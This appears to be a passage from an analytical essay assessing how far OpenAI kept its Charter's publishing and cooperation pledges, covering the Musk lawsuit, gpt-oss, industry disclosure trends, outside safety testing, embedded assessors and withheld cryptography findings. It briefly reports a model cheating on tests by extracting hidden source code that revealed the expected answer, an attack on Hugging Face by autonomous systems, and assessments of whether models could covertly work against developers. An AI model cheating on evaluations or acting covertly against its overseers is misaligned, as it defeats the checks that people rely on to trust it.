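Another is OpenAI's July 2019 agreement with Microsoft, made alongside Microsoft's first investment. It gave Microsoft an exclusive license to commercialize one OpenAI model for a year, during which OpenAI could not open-source the model. OpenAI was then halfway through the staged release of GPT-2, which it justified by the risk of misuse. The order does not name the licensed model, and the restriction it describes covers open-sourcing the model, not publishing research about it. Still, OpenAI had accepted a commercial limit on openness 15 months after the Charter.

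The legal question was whether Musk had attached conditions to the roughly $38 million he gave OpenAI, which was narrower than whether OpenAI had become too secretive. Musk claimed he had given the money on the conditions that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and be open source. OpenAI answered that it was an ordinary gift for its general purposes. Gonzalez Rogers found a genuine dispute about whether Musk had attached those terms and sent the case to trial.

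The jury heard the case over three weeks in the spring of 2026. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to open sourcing and safety after the 2023 Microsoft deal, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). On May 18 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to the judge, who agreed and dismissed the claims.

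The legal ground was the statute of limitations, which gave Musk three years to bring his claim for breach of charitable trust. He filed the federal suit in August 2024 and said he had not discovered the full extent of the wrong until 2023. But he had complained publicly in September 2020 that Microsoft's exclusive license to GPT-3 seemed "like the opposite of open".

The verdict did not address openness. The jurors did not get past the first question on their form, so they made no finding on whether OpenAI had breached any duty to Musk, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision "substantive", but he was describing Musk's delay and his reasons for it. Musk called it a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals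 $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). Even a victory for Musk would have depended on the terms of his donations rather than on the Charter.

### Altman's change of mind and the gpt-oss models

Sutskever predicted in 2023 that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise. Altman said something close to the opposite on January 31, 2025, when a user in a Reddit question-and-answer session asked whether OpenAI would consider publishing its research. He said he was in favor and that the company was discussing it. "I personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here", he wrote, adding that OpenAI needed a different open-source strategy.

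People often quote the remark without its qualifications, which Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025) includes. Altman said that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was not the company's highest priority. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just attracted worldwide attention with R1, a cheap and capable model that it promoted as open source. Altman praised R1 and said OpenAI would have less of a lead than in previous years.

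In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Competition was a reason for OpenAI to hide its methods in 2023, but the timing of this release suggests that competition can also lead a company to be more open, since a competitor's free model had given OpenAI a reason to release something of its own.

The gpt-oss models did not bring back the kind of publishing OpenAI had done before GPT-4, as a comparison of its language models shows.

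| Model | Paper or report | Size | Training data | Training method | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Yes | 1.5 billion parameters | Described and partly released | Described, but training code withheld | Released in stages |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Yes | 175 billion parameters | Sources and proportions listed, but not released | Described | Withheld |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Yes | Withheld | "Publicly available" and licensed data, no details | Brief outline | Withheld |
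| gpt-oss (2025) | Yes | About 117 billion and 21 billion parameters | Described in general terms | Architecture described, training only in outline | Released |

OpenAI stopped releasing the weights of its main language models with GPT-3, but it still explained a good deal in its paper about how to build a similar model. In 2023 it withheld the research as well, which was a sharper departure from traditional publishing. With gpt-oss, it released the weights but disclosed less about the training data than it had for GPT-3.

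### Disclosure across the industry

OpenAI and its main competitors have continued to withhold technical details of their most powerful models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), an annual survey of the field, found that the most capable models are now the least transparent. Developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, number of parameters, dataset size or length of training for several of the most resource-intensive systems. Companies produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025, so universities are not making up for the missing information with comparable systems of their own.

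Falcon's worry about precedent seems justified, in that this kind of secrecy became normal. OpenAI did not necessarily cause this, since Anthropic and Google were under similar commercial pressure and might have stopped disclosing these things anyway. Shared concerns about safety could also have led all three companies to the same policy. But the particular omissions point more toward competition. Knowing the size of a dataset helps another AI company considerably but is of little use to a fraudster, who could not afford to train such a model.

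Stanford HAI notes that outside researchers can still estimate one missing figure, the computing power used in training, and that it has continued to rise. Openness has grown elsewhere in the field. GitHub, a site for sharing code, hosted about 5.6 million AI projects in 2025, and uploads to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, have tripled since 2023.

These figures measure what developers disclose about their models, not how much research they publish. A company could publish hundreds of papers on other subjects while revealing nothing about how it trained its best system. The decline in disclosure is therefore good evidence that the leading companies stopped publishing how they built their largest models, but weak evidence about their research output overall.

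## What OpenAI shared and withheld in 2025 and 2026

The publishing clause led readers to expect OpenAI to share more safety, policy and standards research as its other publishing fell. Counts of published papers are a more direct test of that expectation than disclosure figures for individual models.

### Counting safety papers

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. With the help of o3-mini, an OpenAI model, they classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research, a broad category that includes technical and policy work. They split credit for joint papers, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

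By this measure, OpenAI published 64 papers of all kinds in just over five years, while Google DeepMind published 969. OpenAI's papers averaged 278 citations each, the highest of the eleven institutions, and its safety papers drew far more citations than any university's. Across the five companies, 16% of papers were about safety and reliability, compared with 12% at the universities.

These figures probably understate what OpenAI shared. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, where OpenAI reports much of its safety testing. Their data also seem to lack OpenAI's best-known alignment paper, on training models with human feedback, whose 13,000 citations would have raised the company's citation total by about 70%. The data also begin in 2020, so they cannot show whether OpenAI shared more safety research after the Charter than before it.

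The five companies seem to have published little research on standards. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for terms such as audits, model cards and testing standards, and found the equivalent of only seven papers across all five. A keyword search misses papers that use other words, but seven is very few for a subject that OpenAI had expected to become more important.

A blog post, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), tracks how the share of labs' posts about safety changed over time. Its author collected the titles of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025 and had a Google model estimate how likely each was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. The author then classified the posts as safety or non-safety and fitted a curve to the results. OpenAI's safety share was rising while Anthropic's was falling, and the author concluded that OpenAI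 "seems comparatively much better than it is credited for".

The count is too rough to support strong conclusions. The 59 posts cannot be everything OpenAI published, because Strauss and colleagues credit it with more papers over about half as many years. The author also acknowledges that the method counts every post equally, however much research is behind it.

The safety share can also rise without any increase in safety research. If a company publishes 5 safety posts and 15 others one year, then 5 of each the next, the share doubles from 25% to 50%. OpenAI had stopped explaining how it built its largest models, so a drop in other posts could account for part of the rise.

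### Complaints about withheld research

Counts of published papers also leave out whatever OpenAI decided not to publish. Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the GPT-2 release, left the company in October 2024 partly because of its limits on publishing. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that advising executives and the board on how to prepare for AGI was essentially his dream job. But he wanted more freedom to publish, and Business Insider quotes him as saying that "the constraints have become too much". OpenAI did not respond to Business Insider's request for comment.

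In a passage quoted in Obsolete's *End of an Era*, Brundage wrote that he had not always agreed with OpenAI's stance on reviewing publications, but that some constraints were reasonable in industry. His acceptance of some limits makes his complaint more credible. The complaint also concerns policy research, one of the kinds of research named in the Charter's publishing clause.

In 2025 *WIRED* reported a departing researcher's complaint that OpenAI's economic research was turning into advocacy. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, some experts and insiders told *WIRED* anonymously that OpenAI had grown more cautious about publishing work on economic downsides such as job losses. Friedlander, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the research covered both emerging benefits and places where "societal impacts or disruptions may arise".

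This evidence comes from people who had left OpenAI or would not give their names, so it doesn't establish how much research the company held back. If they are right, though, OpenAI was withholding work for a reason that has little to do with safety or security, since a forecast of job losses wouldn't help a criminal but could embarrass a company that sells the technology causing them.

### Testing by a competitor and by outsiders

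OpenAI has done better on its pledge to cooperate. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models and published the results. Anthropic's tests put models in simulated high-stakes situations, often over many turns of conversation. Anthropic argued that companies should compare notes on such tests because no single team could explore every useful design. VentureBeat reported that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, generally resisted attempts to get around their safeguards well. In the tests, OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

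The exchange is a clear example of the cooperation the Charter describes, since each company let a competitor look for faults in its models and publish the results. It also required little commercial sacrifice, because neither company had to explain how it had built its models.

Since GPT-4, nonprofits and other outside groups have tested OpenAI's models before release. OpenAI arranged outside tests of GPT-5's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers and carry out cyberattacks, among other things.

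The terms of this work have sometimes been restrictive. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested GPT-5.6 Sol that June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR disclosed that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. OpenAI approved the post despite its unflattering finding, but a communications team has an interest in the company's image, and readers cannot know whether it asked for changes.

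### The embedded assessments

In September 2026, Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he did so after details emerged of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, and after Anthropic announced a similar program.

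Ten days later OpenAI published its priorities for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that much of the plan depends on "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a company is adequately managing the risks of some activity, such as training a model. A safety case has to state its assumptions and any remaining risk. OpenAI wanted assessors to check whether the evidence for these arguments is sound and whether its staff had kept to the conditions.

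On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations whose staff would work inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of their tasks, and Transluce published its own description.

| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, including unreleased ones, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers |
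| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The internal workings of models |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Saved versions of the model, samples of its behavior and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task as intended) | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and transcripts, and safety case documents |

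Apollo is sending six people for four months. Transluce's pilot begins in early December and lasts six weeks, and Transluce is not accepting payment. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff in advance and decides on any request for more access.

The assessors write their own reports, but according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI sees the report before release and may ask for the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

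Apollo's terms are similar. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but cannot object to a finding just because it is unfavorable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

OpenAI also gets time to fix problems before the assessors publish them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls this a "responsible disclosure" period, a term the company had also used for GPT-2. Transluce's account of its terms gives no number of days for this period, so outsiders can't easily tell a normal delay from an excessive one.

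If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, the dispute goes first to a contact at OpenAI and then to its executives and the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce may also approach the committee directly. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but belongs to the foundation's board, so no one outside OpenAI arbitrates.

The assessors' best protection is probably their right to explain publicly how OpenAI limited their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls OpenAI's agreement to this an essential part of the pilot. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, soon complained publicly that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo warned that it might be unable to determine whether the models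 can act against users.

Others also thought the program fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

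OpenAI replied that this kind of work had no standards yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors could ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz welcomed the program because nobody had forced OpenAI to create it, but he agreed that it did not fulfill Altman's commitment. His assessment seems fair. The terms Transluce and Apollo describe, which let OpenAI request redactions, also look better than those in June, when METR needed OpenAI's approval for its whole post.

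The restrictions on publishing matter more for the Charter. OpenAI can ask for redactions to protect its intellectual property, so a commercial interest can limit what safety research is shared. The ban on reporting results about internal models also keeps the public from learning about systems that may be more capable than anything OpenAI sells.

### The cryptography findings

On December 5, 2026, OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement with Anthropic that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They found them in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed.

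OpenAI and Anthropic promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) advised moving immediately to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind designed to withstand quantum computers. It relies on different mathematics and does not have the same weaknesses. Both companies brought the conversion of their own systems forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

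They told the public that the weaknesses existed but posed no immediate threat, and that the remedy was to switch. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. They also tightened security around their most capable models and began strengthening safeguards to stop models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

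Withholding the cryptography details is much closer to what the Charter forecast than the secrecy about GPT-4, which was partly competitive. An attacker could directly use a method for breaking encryption, which was not true of information about GPT-4's size. Competition also explains little about the cryptography case, because two competitors made similar discoveries and agreed to keep the details from everyone else.

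Shevlane and Dafoe's test, whether publication helps attackers more than defenders, also supports a delay here. A good defense exists, but putting it in place takes far longer than installing an ordinary software update. Defenders need to know only that they should switch, so the companies could give them most of what they needed without publishing the details of the method, which an attacker would need.

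The reason for withholding the timing is less obvious. The timing might help an adversary judge how quickly AI is improving at cryptography, but it would also show how long the companies waited before telling the public. They also gave no date for publishing the remaining details. The case for secrecy will weaken as more of the internet switches, so their motives will be easier to judge if they are still withholding the details once most of it has.

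According to a summary on Digg, the *New York Times* reported in early December that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The joint statement did not announce a pause. The companies argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that people come to trust cryptographic systems that survive repeated attempts to break them.

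They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued that week in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If legitimate researchers stop, an adversary may find the same weakness and tell nobody. The argument supports continuing the work and delaying publication of the details. But if others are likely to make the discovery anyway, withholding it only gives people a limited time to replace the vulnerable systems.

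OpenAI had been far more open with another mathematical discovery two months earlier. On October 18, its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), OpenAI published the proof and a computer-checkable version on October 26. Mathematicians could verify and build on the result without access to the models.

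OpenAI released a harmless proof within eight days and held back a harmful method, which suggests that it considers danger when deciding what to publish. This is weaker evidence of a general commitment to openness, because proving a famous conjecture brings prestige and competitors can learn little from the proof about how OpenAI trained the model that found it.

### "Our principles" and the Charter

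On April 26, 2026, Altman published "Our principles", a newer statement of what OpenAI stood for. It lists five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. In June, OpenAI (2026) wrote in its public policy agenda that these principles guided its work.

The new document covers cooperation in more detail than research. Under "Resilience", Altman wrote that OpenAI would work with other companies, governments and society on the risks of AI, and that no laboratory could ensure a good future alone. He also expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This goes beyond the Charter's general pledge to cooperate with other institutions, because Altman anticipated that OpenAI might have to wait for a solution.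 He did not say what would start such a period or who would decide that it was over.

"Our principles" does not discuss publishing research. Altman neither repeated the forecast of less traditional publishing nor promised to share safety, policy or standards research. He did write that the fear over GPT-2's weights was misplaced, but that remark is about releasing a model, not publishing research. He also wrote that OpenAI deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny", but he made no commitment about what information the company would give outsiders so they could scrutinize it.

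Altman also promised that OpenAI would be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". His example was periods when the company might have to trade some of its users' freedom for more resilience. He did not mention the Charter, which left it unclear whether the new principles replaced it. The Charter was still online, so OpenAI had two public statements of principles, and only the older one dealt with publishing. OpenAI may see them as compatible, and nothing in the newer document contradicts the publishing clause. But since Altman had promised transparency, he had good reason to say whether the clause still applied.
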